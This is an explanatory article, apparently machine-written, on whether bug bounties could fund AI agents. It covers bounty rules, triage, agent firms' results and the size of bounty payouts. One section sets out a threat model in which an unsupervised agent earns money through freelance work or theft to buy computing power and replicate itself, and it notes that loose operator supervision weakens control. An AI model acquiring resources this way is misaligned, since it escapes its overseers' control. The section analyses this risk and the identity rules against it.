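# Bug bounties and vulnerability research as income for AI agents

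## How a bug bounty turns a software flaw into a payment

A bug bounty program is a standing offer by an organization to pay outsiders who report vulnerabilities in systems it names. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the system should forbid, such as reading a stranger's messages or running their own code on a company's server. Companies have offered rewards as small as a T-shirt, and people have talked of single payments as high as $5 million, according to Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports* (2026).

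AI agents now look for such flaws too. An AI agent is a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) that runs tools in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as sending a request to a website, ordinary software carries it out, and the model reads the result and proposes the next action. Whether bounties are good income for an agent matters for AI safety because an agent acting without human supervision might try to earn money this way and use it to buy computing power. The answer depends a good deal on the steps between discovery and payment, since a report can fail at almost any of them.

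### Programs, platforms and invitations

Many organizations run a vulnerability disclosure program (VDP), which accepts reports of vulnerabilities but usually pays nothing for them. A VDP has a published policy that permits outsiders to test particular systems. Manfra (2019), an official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, announced a draft order requiring federal civilian agencies to publish such policies. The order, CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, does not require agencies to pay bounties.

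Organizations that pay bounties often use a platform such as HackerOne, Bugcrowd or Intigriti to run their programs, check reports and pass on payments. Public programs are open to anyone who meets the platform's conditions, while private programs admit only researchers the organization has invited or approved. Under HackerOne's *Code of Conduct*, members may not reveal even that a private program exists, so newcomers cannot easily tell how much paid work is available only by invitation.

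### Finding a flaw and proving it

Suppose a hunter picks GitHub, the website where programmers store and share code. GitHub takes bug reports through HackerOne. The hunter first reads the scope, which lists the systems the program covers and the kinds of findings it accepts. Under GitHub's *Rules of Engagement*, hunters must stay away from sites that other companies operate under GitHub's web address.

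Researchers who don't read a program's rules can do careful work without getting paid. GitHub publishes a list of findings it will not pay for, and its *Raising the bar* explains why it also generally rejects reports of attacks that work only if the victim first chooses to trust malicious material, such as by downloading a stranger's code. GitHub acknowledges that many of these reports are well written and accurate in what they observe, but it considers the decision to trust the material the user's own.

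The next step is the search, and hardly anyone pays for the search itself. Google's *Duplicates* describes a partial exception, a grants program that pays some researchers even when they find nothing. GitHub lets hunters use automated tools but forbids heavy traffic. Scanning one machine once is fine, but a hunter who sends 65,000 requests in two minutes makes the work ineligible for a reward and may lose their account. This limit particularly affects AI agents, because speed is much of their advantage over people.

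After finding a flaw, the hunter must show that it can be exploited. The usual evidence is a proof of concept, which is a set of steps or a short program that carries out the attack without doing damage. GitHub treats a report as incomplete if it describes what a flaw could lead to but doesn't demonstrate it, and HackerOne rejects reports that nobody can reproduce or that rely on a video alone. HackerOne's rules on safe testing also limit how far a demonstration can go, so a hunter may not copy a whole database when a single record would prove the flaw.

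Intigriti asks for a tangible gain to the attacker, so a real defect, such as one that exposes another user's notification settings, may not count as a vulnerability. A hunter may also spot a flaw in the code of an administrator's panel but have no administrator account to test it with. Intigriti's staff then forward the report as undecided, and the hunter has to wait.

### Triage, and the race to be first

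The hunter now submits the report. HackerOne requires researchers to pass an identity check before submitting to a paid program. Lee, who runs HackerOne's operations, reports in *Navigating the AI Wave* (2026) that the platform introduced this rule between July and September 2026. Vulnerability disclosure programs (VDPs) remain open to everyone.

The next step is triage, which determines whether a report is real, new and in scope. According to HackerOne's *How Hai Triage Works*, an automated system typically assesses a report within 5 to 15 minutes of its arrival and can close it when it has enough information and confidence. Lee says such agents process close to half of reports, all of them clear-cut cases such as spam and obvious duplicates, and that a comment from the researcher sends a closed report back to a person. Human analysts handle the rest. If an analyst asks for more information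 and the report then sits for more than 30 days, it closes automatically, according to HackerOne's *Report States*.

After a report passes the platform's check, the client's own staff review it. Under GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, the company's employees "trust but verify" the platform's work, check again for scope and duplicates, and calculate the severity themselves. A company may also acknowledge a flaw but choose not to fix it. Intigriti's *Submission states & close reasons* classifies such reports as accepted risk, which is outside the normal route where acceptance starts the bounty process. A report is valid if triage confirms that it describes a real vulnerability within the program's rules, but HackerOne says that further review can in rare cases show a confirmed report to be a duplicate.

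A duplicate is a report of a real flaw that someone else reported first, and it normally earns nothing. GitHub pays only the first report that it can fully reproduce. Google admits that researchers have lost weeks of work because a rival reported the same bug shortly before them, in one case by seconds. Hunters have no sure way to know in advance that a report is a duplicate, because the earlier report is usually confidential. Intigriti also closes reports of problems that the client already knew about from tests it had commissioned.

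The rule exists because a company pays for information that leads to a fix, and a second copy leads to no further fix. Bugcrowd's *Introduction to Bug Bounty Duplicates* summarizes this as "touch the code, pay the bug". If a researcher finds ten places where an attacker can slip commands into a database, and each needs its own repair, the client owes ten rewards. If fifty pages all lack a protection that one change would switch on everywhere, it owes one. The rule also discourages abuse. If a program paid every reporter in full, hunters would be tempted to have friends file the same flaw again. Splitting one reward among all reporters creates a similar temptation unless the shares shrink very fast with each additional report.

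A researcher who builds on a flaw someone else has already reported can still get partial credit. In Intigriti's example, one researcher reports a minor flaw, and another later combines it with a new one to run code on the server. The second researcher gets credit for the additional harm. Rao writes in *Does it matter who submitted the finding first?* that on the platform Cantina, the order of submission matters for bounties but not in competitions.

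A fuller demonstration can raise a hunter's reward, but someone else may report the bug first while the hunter is working on the demonstration. Google advises researchers to report bugs early, even before they can exploit them, and to add the rest of the demonstration later. Reporting early is risky at GitHub, which insists on a working proof.

### What a flaw is worth

The reward depends largely on severity, which is how much harm a vulnerability could do. Most of the platforms' own guidance rates severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives a score from 0 to 10. The score is higher if an attacker can exploit the flaw over the internet, needs no special account, and does not have to trick another person into doing anything. It also rises with the damage the attacker could do by exposing secrets, altering data, or disrupting services.

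By default, Intigriti scores the attack that its staff can reproduce from the report's instructions. A flaw that lets an attacker run a script in someone's browser scores far higher if the hunter shows that it leads to control of a privileged machine. But a client may choose to score by type of flaw and ignore what the hunter built on top of it, so the same discovery can fall into quite different payment bands. The hunter cannot take the client's choice to mediation.

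Veriff, which checks people's identities online, runs a private program on Intigriti with these rewards. The program groups Veriff's systems into tiers, and flaws in Tier 1 systems pay the most.

| Severity (CVSS score) | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.1–3.9) | €50–250 | €25–75 | €5–25 |
| Medium (4.0–6.9) | €300–1,000 | €100–300 | €30–100 |
| High (7.0–8.9) | €1,250–2,000 | €300–500 | €100–200 |
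| Critical (9.0–9.4) | €2,000–2,500 | €500–1,250 | €200–400 |
| Exceptional (9.5–10.0) | €3,000–4,000 | €1,250–2,000 | €400–500 |

Within Tier 1, the highest reward is 80 times the lowest, and one exceptional finding can earn as much as sixteen low-severity findings when all are paid the maximum for their severity. Rewards also depend on the affected system. A critical flaw in a Tier 3 system earns €200 to €400, about as much as a modest medium-severity flaw in Tier 1. Other programs pay on very different scales, but a hunter who finds many small flaws will generally earn less than one who finds a few grave ones. GitHub now gives merchandise instead of money for reports that lead to a fix but don't show significant security impact.

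After an award, HackerOne typically pays the researcher within ten business days of having both the client's money and the personal details that the law requires of a payee (HackerOne, 2026). If the researcher does not supply those details, HackerOne may give the reward to a charity. Researchers are responsible for their own taxes.

### What reputation is for

Checking a bad report takes a company about as much attention as checking a good one, so platforms give each researcher a reputation score based on their record of valid reports. According to HackerOne's *Reputation*, everyone starts with 100 points, gains 7 for a valid report, and loses 5 for one that does not hold up and 10 for spam. A duplicate of a valid report earns 2 points if the researcher filed it before the original became public. Bounties add 10 to 50 points, depending on how the amount compares with that program's average.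 A large reward from a small program can therefore add as many points as a far larger one elsewhere, so reputation does not measure money earned.

Researchers with high scores become eligible for private invitations, and those whose scores fall may submit fewer reports. Programs can also require a minimum Signal, which HackerOne's *Signal and Impact* defines as average reputation per report. Node.js, widely used open-source software for running JavaScript programs, set its minimum at 1.0. HackerOne gives 7 points for a valid report and deducts 5 for one closed as not applicable, so a researcher with equal numbers of each would have a Signal of exactly 1.0. Under Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026), researchers with no Signal have been unable to submit through HackerOne since February 19, 2026, and must contact the project's security staff another way.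 New hunters, whether human or AI, therefore spend some of their early work building a record.

### Why permission stops at the edge of the scope

Testing someone else's system for weaknesses looks much like the start of a break-in, and the legal difference is largely whether the owner has given permission. Organizations give it through a safe harbor, a statement that they authorize good-faith research and will not take legal action over it. HackerOne's *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement* defines good faith as accessing a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a flaw, taking care to avoid harm, and using the findings mainly to make such systems safer. GitHub likewise treats research that follows its policy as "authorized" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against computer misuse.

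A company can authorize testing only on its own systems, and GitHub says it cannot bind third parties. Large websites usually rely on services run by other firms, so a hunter who follows a flaw from one machine to the next can leave the permitted area without noticing. Permission can also depend on the person. Veriff treats any testing by a researcher it has not yet approved as unauthorized, with no reward and no safe harbor. A hunter who tests without permission therefore risks legal action as well as losing the reward.

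### Three ways for AI to take part

In the simplest case, a human bug hunter directs the work and uses an AI model to read code, suggest possible attacks or tidy the report. HackerOne encourages this and GitHub welcomes it, and both hold the person responsible for whatever the tool produces.

In the second case, an agent does most of the searching, and its operator is the person or company that starts it, answers for it and receives its rewards. HackerOne calls these agents "hackbots". Its code bars them from working fully autonomously and requires human experts to investigate and confirm each potential vulnerability before submission. When Prins first announced these principles in *Welcome, Hackbots*, he wrote that hackbots must not operate in a fully autonomous manner "yet", a word the current code omits. The operator's net income is the rewards minus the cost of computing and human checks,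 including the cost of searches that find nothing. The difference between a person using AI and an operator is a matter of degree, and someone who approves an agent's findings after a quick glance is near the border.

HackerOne's rules make no provision for an unsupervised agent, meaning one with no human operator. They call for a human to confirm the finding and for a person or business to hold the account. To pay a reward, HackerOne asks for a name, address, nationality, identity document and image, so that it can send the money lawfully and file tax forms. Under these rules, a bounty that an agent earns belongs to its operator.

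## Four views on whether this is good income for an AI agent

If a bounty belongs to the operator, the simplest question is whether an operator can make a living from it. Firms that build hunting agents tend to present the work as valuable. Sceptics call it a poor business, and some people who run bounty programs expect payments for routine flaws to disappear as finding them gets cheaper. Writers on AI risk worry instead that an agent with no operator might earn enough to cover its own costs. People can hold more than one of these views. The founder of the best-known hunting firm has defended the quality of his agent's work and admitted in the same interview that it loses money.

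### Agents already compete with leading hunters

In June 2025 the startup XBOW announced that its agent, also called XBOW, had reached the top of HackerOne's US ranking. In *The Road to Top 1*, Nico Waisman, the company's head of security, describes the agent as a fully autonomous penetration tester, meaning that it attacks systems with their owners' permission to find weaknesses. A person can study only a few websites at a time, but Waisman writes that XBOW can scan thousands of web applications at once and finish a thorough test in a few hours.

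Much of the engineering went into deciding where to look. XBOW's software read the scopes and policies of bounty programs, and staff sorted out some of what it could not parse. A scoring system then ranked the targets by features such as login forms and the number of reachable pages. It also grouped nearly identical sites, because a flaw in one was likely to recur in the others. After the agent searched a target, programs called validators checked its findings. For an attack that plants a script in a web page, the validator opened the page in a browser and checked that the script had run. This matters for income because catching false alarms automatically leaves less work for paid experts.

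XBOW's search for bugs is autonomous, but people do other parts of the work. Its security team reviewed every report before submission, as HackerOne requires. XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, told CyberScoop in *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* that people choose the target and validate the findings.

Shinobi (2026), a company with a rival agent, says it nearly stayed out of bounty programs because it thought the easy flaws must be gone, but then decided that crowded programs were the best test of whether its agent could find what others had missed. The agent first works out what an application is for, how data moves through it and where its developers took trust for granted, and then plans attacks. In one program, it noticed that a request in a drafts feature included a user's identifier. When it put in someone else's identifier, the application returned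 personal information about people in other organizations. Finding this flaw required some understanding of who was supposed to own which data.

Shinobi says its agent topped HackerOne's business leaderboard on August 10, 2026, while working on a handful of programs in parallel, and that the company mostly reported severe flaws. The company disputes the common belief that AI struggles with business logic flaws, where an attacker misuses a process that works as programmed. Shinobi's staff checked every report by hand and edited the wording slightly.

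FireCompass (2026), which ran its own agent on HackerOne from April to July 2026, argues that the remaining limit is speed. Most of the real flaws its agent reported were duplicates, which the company blames on its own staffing. It paid for one shift of human review a day, so findings sat in the queue while competitors filed the same bugs. It also steered the agent toward newly listed systems, where fewer rivals had looked. It says the whole effort cost less per month than a junior tester's salary. This suggests that an operator who wants more income should hire more reviewers. That's plausible for one firm, but competitors can hire reviewers too, and only one firm can be the first to report each bug.

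The platforms give the optimists some support. Prins wrote in *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity* that AI hackbots were already winning bounties. Dave Gerry, Bugcrowd's chief executive, said in IT Brew's *Could AI tools put bug bounty hunters out of work?* that AI lets hunters search at a scale and speed the industry has never seen, though he was talking about people using AI.

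Everyone quoted so far has something to sell. XBOW, Shinobi and FireCompass sell security testing to companies, so a place on a leaderboard advertises their services, and they report ranks and acceptance rates from these campaigns but no earnings. Hacktron, another firm that builds agents, says it earned $170,000 for finding five ways around a protective filter in a challenge run by the web company Vercel. But Hacktron describes itself as a small team of hackers, and we can't tell from the prize alone how much of the work its agents did.

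### A leaderboard place is not a salary

Sceptics point out that HackerOne ranked XBOW by reputation, not money earned. By XBOW's own account, most of its reports that had been confirmed but not yet fixed went to vulnerability disclosure programs. An agent that files many sound reports with such programs can rise quickly without earning much. The comparison with human hunters is also lopsided. Michiel Prins of HackerOne pointed out to CyberScoop that XBOW is a company with venture funding and several people behind it, and HackerOne has since separated companies from individuals in its rankings.

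A deeper doubt is whether agents can find flaws that are hard to test for. Casey Ellis, the founder of Bugcrowd and still an adviser to it, told CyberScoop that agents' findings vary wildly in impact but are all "relatively easy to test for, and easy to programmatically confirm". Language models do well, he said, when they have firm instructions and clear feedback. An agent that plants a script can see whether it runs and try again until it does. A refund process that lets a customer collect twice gives no such signal, because every step works as designed. Prins similarly said that to find a loophole in a workflow, an AI has to understand what the application is meant to do and the business around it, which he thought was hard for a machine.

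Amélie Koran, who has worked on security for Walmart and the US government, looked at XBOW's profile and called its findings "surface material". If she is right, that is bad for income, because shallow flaws tend to earn small bounties and other people's tools find them too, which means more duplicates. De Moor disagreed and promised examples of harder bugs.

These judgments date from 2025, and Koran's has held up less well than Ellis's. The largest group of flaws that Shinobi reported in 2026 consisted of cases like the swapped identifier, which a simple scanner would often miss. These flaws still fit Ellis's rule, because an agent that suspects one user can reach another user's data can make the request and see what comes back. An agent may therefore find serious flaws and still depend on quick confirmation.

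De Moor told CyberScoop that XBOW's bug hunting had earned less than the system cost to run, although many payouts were still pending. He called the system "quite compute intensive and not cheap". The company gave the agent a time budget for certain tasks, and engineers took more than 100 attempts at a task as a sign that the model needed adjusting, so the cost included their work as well as computing. De Moor expected better data centers to lower the cost, but that is a forecast about later agents and doesn't rebut the sceptics' account of his agent in 2025.

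In August 2025, Waisman (2025) announced in *XBOW on HackerOne* that the company's main mission on the platform was over and that it would concentrate on customers who run XBOW on their software before release. He said the question of whether an AI could match human researchers had been settled on the leaderboard, and that the tool does the most good before software goes public. He did not say that bounties paid too little. Still, a firm with one of the strongest records in agent bug hunting chose to earn its money by selling the agent, and FireCompass and Shinobi also treat HackerOne as a place to prove a product. Bounties could be a good way to demonstrate an agent but a poor source of revenue.

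### Rewards may shrink as finding gets cheaper

Kara Sprague, HackerOne's chief executive, accepts that agents are good at a large part of the work, but writes in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* (2026) that basic bug hunting is becoming a commodity. AI finds familiar patterns cheaply. Once one flaw surfaces, it can also search a company's code for every other instance in minutes, which used to take a researcher days. A company that can run that search itself has little need to pay for the results one at a time.

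In *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*, a November 2026 interview with HackerOne CEO Sprague, Zorz (2026) wrote, "Bounty payouts reward scarcity". Sprague said that routine findings will become harder to earn money from, because programs have less reason to pay for bugs that automated tools find easily. Prins had already advised HackerOne's clients to keep reviewing their reward tables as hackbots got better at low- and medium-severity flaws.

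Sprague's other argument is against the claim that agents win by running in parallel. Models trained on similar data tend to look for similar things, she writes, so a hundred runs of one model produce "variations of one kind", while a hundred human researchers bring a hundred different starting points. If she is right, running more copies of an agent on the same target brings a less than proportional gain. Competing operators who rent the same model would also be racing to find the same flaws, with only one reward for each flaw. Operators can reply that the tools and instructions around a model differ from firm to firm. Shinobi, for example, credits its results largely to the way its agent plans before it attacks.

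Sprague does not predict the end of bounties. She reports that total payouts through HackerOne rose in the first half of 2026, and that researchers who do what models cannot are pulling ahead. HackerOne's business depends on clients continuing to value outside researchers, so she has a commercial reason to call them indispensable. She also declined to say how long the human advantage will last, but her reasoning doesn't depend on it. If agents learn to find business logic flaws reliably, those will become routine too, and an operator might earn well only in the months between when the first agent can find a certain kind of flaw and when everyone's can.

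Bruce Schneier, a security technologist who advises FireCompass, suggests that period could be short. "When a capability gets cheap, everyone gets it at once," he says in FireCompass' *AI Pentest Agent Reaches HackerOne's Top 3 on a $5,000-a-Month Budget* (2026). He was urging defenders to adopt such tools quickly. If they do, they will catch more flaws before release and leave fewer for outsiders to report. The firms that sell hunting agents will then have helped shrink the bounty market they used to demonstrate their products.

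Some program owners have already changed what they pay for. In April 2026, Google revised its rewards for Android and Chrome to favor kinds of flaws that are still difficult for AI tools, according to IT Brew's *Is AI decimating the bug bounty industry?*. Others have stopped paying altogether, mostly because of worthless reports rather than because flaws had become too easy to find. Turso, which makes a database, ended its rewards because a worthless report takes perhaps a minute to generate and hours to read and answer. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the data-transfer tool curl, told Computer Weekly that he wanted to remove the incentive to send in poorly researched reports.

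An operator with a careful agent loses out when bugs become easier to find, because a good report is then worth less. The operator also loses out when reports become easier to write, because good ones get buried among bad ones. Ellis (2026) estimates in *Needle problem?* that useful and useless submissions have both grown about tenfold, because sending one now takes almost no effort. He says triage queues are breaking because they are designed never to miss anything.

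The main argument against this view is that the supply of flaws keeps growing. Ellis told CyberScoop in 2025 that developers introduce new vulnerabilities every day and that automated hunters leave plenty behind. Sprague herself says that every AI system a company deploys gives attackers another target. Whether the opportunity passes depends on whether the number of agents looking for flaws grows faster than the stock of flaws worth paying for.

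### Money for an agent that nobody supervises

An agent that supported itself would need money for computing power, and more if it ran copies of itself. In July 2023, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed a threat model called autonomous replication and adaptation, which concerns agents that can acquire resources, copy themselves and cope with new problems outside the laboratory. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) lists steps from that threat model, including making money, "for example through freelance work or cybercrime", and spending money or other resources on more computing power. METR's framework does not require an agent to steal the files that make up its own model or to escape its developer.

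Hunting for bug bounties is a kind of freelance work, though it isn't among the examples in that list. The work needs no employer, the client can check the result, and a good finding can pay well. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* evaluates the copying step, in which an AI system transfers a complete model, so it doesn't help settle whether an agent could fund itself.

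*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) argues that access to cryptocurrency should count as a dangerous capability. Cryptocurrency is easy to exchange for goods and services, so an agent that acquires it has in effect acquired resources, including the computing power it would need to replicate. Some safety tests already check whether a model can set up a Bitcoin wallet, but the agent would still have to get money to put in it.

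*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that a capable AI released without safeguards might copy the methods of North Korea, which has taken billions through computer intrusions and stolen cryptocurrency, and spend the proceeds on larger projects. An agent that can find flaws to report could also find flaws to exploit, so its bounty record is partly a measure of what it could do illegally, whether or not bounties would ever support it.

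For bounties, the reply to this worry is that identity rules like HackerOne's require the money to go to an identified person or business. HackerOne lets children above 13 take part, but a parent or legal guardian must claim their bounties, according to IT Brew. An agent, unlike a teenager, has no legal identity, so its operator collects the reward, and an agent with an operator who answers for it is not unsupervised.

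This is a strong reply where such rules apply, but it covers only part of the worry. It doesn't address theft, METR's other example, because theft bypasses bounty platforms. An operator could also supervise an agent very loosely and spend its winnings on more computing for it. The operator would still be formally responsible for the agent but would have much less control over it.

### Where the views part

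Some of the disagreement is about the meaning of words, such as whether an agent is "autonomous" if people choose its targets and check its work afterward. Most of it concerns five questions that evidence can at least partly answer.

1. How much do bounty programs and prizes pay in total, and how is the money spread? If a few hunters collect most of it, the size of the market says little about what a typical agent would earn.
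2. What have agents really won? The optimists mostly cite ranks, so the test is how much money came with them, and how much of the work people did.
3. Do the rewards cover the costs? De Moor said in 2025 that XBOW's did not. FireCompass reports a low monthly bill for 2026, which would show a profit only if the rewards were larger.
4. Can rewards survive a flood of agents? Sprague expects routine findings to lose value while harder ones keep paying, and the maintainers who ended their programs found that checking reports had become too expensive at any level of reward.
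5. Who can be paid? The answer decides whether an unsupervised agent could draw on this income at all, and it depends on how widely rules like HackerOne's apply and how well they work.

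## How much bounty programs pay, and to whom

Between July 2024 and June 2025, HackerOne's clients paid researchers $81 million in bounties and bonuses, 13% more than the year before. According to HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report 2025/2026* (2025), the average bounty was $1,090, and about 1,950 programs spent an average of $42,000 each.

HackerOne (2026) puts total bounty payments at $89.1 million for the next twelve months, up to June 2026. Most of the increase came from a rise in valid reports, from about 84,900 to 92,194. The average payment per valid report rose only slightly, from about $954 to $966.

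Growth seems to have sped up during 2026. Sprague told Zorz that payouts rose 26% year on year in the first half of 2026 and faster still in the third quarter. Since payouts over the full twelve months grew by only 10%, they probably fell in the second half of 2025. If clients paid the earlier $81 million evenly across the two half-years, they paid about $51 million in the first half of 2026, a rate of roughly $100 million a year. This estimate is rough because Sprague may have counted payments that the annual figure leaves out.

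### Most programs pay little

Most programs pay less than the $42,000 average. HackerOne's ten largest programs paid $21.6 million of the $81 million, and its hundred largest paid $51.4 million, or 63%. The other 1,850 or so paid $29.6 million, an average of about $16,000 each. At the average bounty, $16,000 pays for around 15 findings a year, and every hunter on the program competes for them. If some of these programs are unpaid vulnerability disclosure programs, the average for the rest is somewhat higher.

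For an agent whose main advantage is searching thousands of sites at once, the small programs offer about $30 million a year in total, in small amounts spread over many targets. Most of the money is in a hundred programs, where an agent probably faces the strongest competition.

The security company Sophos runs a program closer to the ordinary size. In *Bug bounties in the mythos era*, Sophos reports that it has paid $599,695 through Bugcrowd since December 2017, or around $70,000 a year. Hunters submitted 7,091 reports, and Sophos paid for 1,343 of them, at an average of $447. The average across all reports, paid and unpaid, was $85.

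Some programs pay even less. Wordfence (2026), which pays for reports of flaws in add-ons for the website software WordPress, paid out $12,402 in December 2025. It paid an average of $83.23 per valid report within its scope, and its highest single bounty was $1,502. An operator who earned that average and spent $100 per valid report on computing and checking would have lost money.

Pay also varies with the kind of flaw. HackerOne publishes total rewards and the number of valid reports for each kind, and dividing the first by the second gives a rough average reward per report. The average for paid reports is probably higher, because some valid reports go to VDPs, which generally don't pay.

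| Kind of flaw | Rewards, July 2024–June 2025 | Valid reports | Rewards per valid report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconfiguration | $2.72 million | 6,105 | $445 |
| Information disclosure (a system reveals data it should keep private) | $4.68 million | 8,013 | $584 |
| Cross-site scripting (an attacker plants a script in a web page) | $8.38 million | 13,197 | $635 |
| Improper access control (a system lets users do what their account shouldn't allow) | $8.80 million | 8,787 | $1,001 |
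| Business logic errors | $2.26 million | 2,001 | $1,131 |
| Insecure direct object reference (a user swaps in someone else's identifier) | $7.61 million | 6,016 | $1,265 |
| Server-side request forgery (an attacker makes a company's server send requests for them) | $1.52 million | 822 | $1,851 |

The swapped-identifier flaw that Shinobi's agent found belongs to a group that pays about twice as much per report as cross-site scripting. Business logic errors, which many people think are the hardest for agents, don't pay much of a premium. Valid reports of them rose 19% in the year while total rewards fell 5%, so the average payment dropped by about a fifth, though the new reports may have described milder flaws. Either way, these figures give little support to the idea that hunters can protect their income by moving to harder work. Many are still moving to it. According to Sprague, 72% of researchers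 in HackerOne's 2026 survey called business logic flaws their fastest-growing category.

### What the large companies pay directly

Several of the largest technology companies take reports directly rather than through a platform. Google paid $17.1 million to 747 researchers in 2025, according to heise online's *Google*, an average of about $22,900 each. In 2023 it paid $10 million to 632 people, an average of about $15,800.

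In 2025, Google paid just over $3.7 million for flaws in Chrome, over $3.5 million for cloud services, over $2.9 million for Android devices and over $890,000 for AI products, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025*. Open-source software was a small part of the total, with rewards averaging about $5,300 for 62 of 192 reports.

Google also pays researchers at live hacking events, which they can attend only by invitation. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* lists four such events, with rewards of about $2.9 million, or 17% of the year's total. At one event, on cloud services, researchers filed 130 reports and earned $1.6 million, an average of more than $12,000 a report.

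Microsoft paid over $20 million to 562 researchers for 2,531 reports between July 2025 and June 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* (2026). Microsoft (2025) had reported paying $17 million to 344 researchers a year earlier. The number of paid researchers rose 63% while the total paid rose 18%, so the average per researcher fell from about $49,000 to about $35,600.

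eSecurity Planet suggests that AI has let more people in and brought more reports of simple flaws. Microsoft also widened what it pays for. ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* describes a policy of rewarding flaws in open-source and third-party components, which brought more than 300 extra reports and over $800,000 in awards. That is roughly $2,700 for each extra report, about a third of Microsoft's overall average of $7,900. It explains only part of the fall, because 300 reports are a small share of 2,531.

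Apple has paid over $35 million to more than 800 researchers since it opened its program to the public in 2020, probably $6 million to $7 million a year. Meta's program is the smallest of the four, paying over $4 million in 2025 (Meta, 2025). It paid for about 800 of roughly 13,000 reports, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta Paid Out $4 Million via Bug Bounty Program in 2025* (2025). The average payment was therefore about $5,000, but only about one report in sixteen was paid.

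### The size of the whole market

Adding up these totals risks counting the same money twice. Salesforce paid over $6.2 million in bounties in 2025, but HackerOne lists it among its main programs, so most or all of that money is already in HackerOne's total. The Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta totals are mostly separate, and together with HackerOne's $89.1 million they come to about $137 million a year.

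Companies that take reports themselves can still pay through a platform, so there may be some overlap here too. If HackerOne's total already included everything Microsoft and Meta paid, which is unlikely, the sum would fall to about $113 million.

The larger uncertainty comes from what the sum leaves out. It includes nothing from Bugcrowd or Intigriti, nothing from other companies that run their own programs, and little from cryptocurrency. HackerOne says its figures underrepresent blockchain software, the shared ledgers on which cryptocurrencies run, and the sum omits Immunefi, a platform that specializes in such software. Russia's Standoff Bug Bounty adds only about $2 million, according to CNews' *Итоги года на Standoff Bug Bounty* (2026).

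A reasonable range for the whole market is $150 million to $300 million a year. At the low end, the payers missing from the sum would pay only about $13 million, which seems too little given that Bugcrowd is a large platform. At the high end, they would pay $163 million, nearly twice as much as HackerOne's clients. About $200 million seems the best single guess. If it is too low, the most likely reason is large cryptocurrency bounties, because one award of several million dollars would raise the total by a few percent.

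### A small group earns much of the money

HackerOne's top 100 researchers earned $31.8 million in the year to June 2025, or 39% of everything its clients paid. They averaged $318,000. The top ten averaged $760,000 and the other ninety about $269,000. The highest earner made $1,079,738.

These figures can hardly be lifetime earnings, though HackerOne leaves some doubt by calling the hundred "all-time earners". HackerOne's *Hacker Powered Security Report 2019* already counted six people with more than $1 million in lifetime rewards, so a lifetime total of only $7.6 million for the top ten would be implausibly low six years later. If HackerOne picked the hundred by lifetime earnings and then added up what they made in one year, the hundred highest earners of that year made at least as much.

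For researchers generally, HackerOne reports average earnings of $39,500 over twelve months and a median of $13,800. The median for everyone who earned a bounty is probably lower. Dividing the $81 million total payout by $39,500 gives only about 2,050 people, and 1,825 researchers who had recently submitted a valid report answered HackerOne's survey that summer. The survey is unlikely to have reached nearly every paid hunter, so HackerOne probably left many small earners out of the average. The average also excludes people who searched and found nothing.

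Many hunters also hunt part-time, which makes the median hard to compare with a salary. In the same survey, 31% said they hunted for one to nine hours a week, and 29% for thirty hours or more. An agent can run all day, so a typical hunter's income could understate what an equally skilled agent would earn, but the cost of running the agent would also rise with the hours.

Figures from the Russian platform Standoff provide a check on a separate group of hunters. Standoff had 32,000 registered researchers in 2025 and paid out just over 160 million roubles. CNews reports that 43 of them earned more than 1 million roubles each (about $12,000), including six who earned more than 5 million. Those 43 therefore received at least 67 million roubles, or about 42% of the money, though they were roughly one in 750 of those registered. Most registered users probably never submit a report, but the pattern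 is close to HackerOne's.

Companies that run their own programs publish the total paid and the number of people paid, so readers can calculate averages but not medians. The figures in the last row come from Meta's *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025).

| Group | Period | Total paid | People | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackerOne, top 10 | July 2024–June 2025 | $7.6 million | 10 | $760,000 |
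| HackerOne, top 100 | July 2024–June 2025 | $31.8 million | 100 | $318,000 |
| Apple | Since 2020 | Over $35 million | Over 800 | About $44,000 |
| Microsoft | July 2025–June 2026 | Over $20 million | 562 | About $35,600 |
| Google | 2025 | $17.1 million | 747 | About $22,900 |
| Meta | 2024 | Over $2.3 million | Nearly 200 | About $11,500 |

Apple's average in the table covers several years, so its researchers earned much less than that per year. One person can also earn from several companies, which the averages don't capture. But a few top earners raise the averages a great deal. The top researcher on Google's leaderboard earned $811,000 in 2025, about 35 times the average of $22,900, so the typical researcher there almost certainly received less than the average.

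An operator whose agent performs like a typical paid hunter should expect rewards closer to $13,800 a year than to $318,000, before costs. To earn more, the agent would have to match the best few dozen people on a platform, or do mediocre work on enough programs for the small rewards to add up.

### Why the largest rewards are a poor guide

The largest advertised rewards are far above these averages. Apple offers $2 million for a chain of flaws that matches the capabilities of spyware sold to governments, and bonuses can raise that above $5 million, according to the announcement quoted in *Evolution of Apple Security Bounty Program*. OpenAI advertises up to $172,000, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

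The largest payments these companies have disclosed are much smaller. Apple says it has paid $500,000 each for several reports, Google has paid $250,000 for attacks that broke out of Chrome's protective sandbox, and Microsoft's largest reward in its latest year was $200,000. A hunter pursuing one of these rewards may spend months on a single target and get nothing.

A hunter's expected income from a target is the reward multiplied by the chance of winning it, minus the cost of trying. The median bounty on HackerOne in 2023 was $500, according to Security Affairs' *HackerOne awarded over $300 million bug hunters*. Four near-certain bounties of that size are worth about $2,000 before costs, the same on average as an attempt at a $2 million reward with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, but the hunter who tries for the larger reward will almost always earn nothing.

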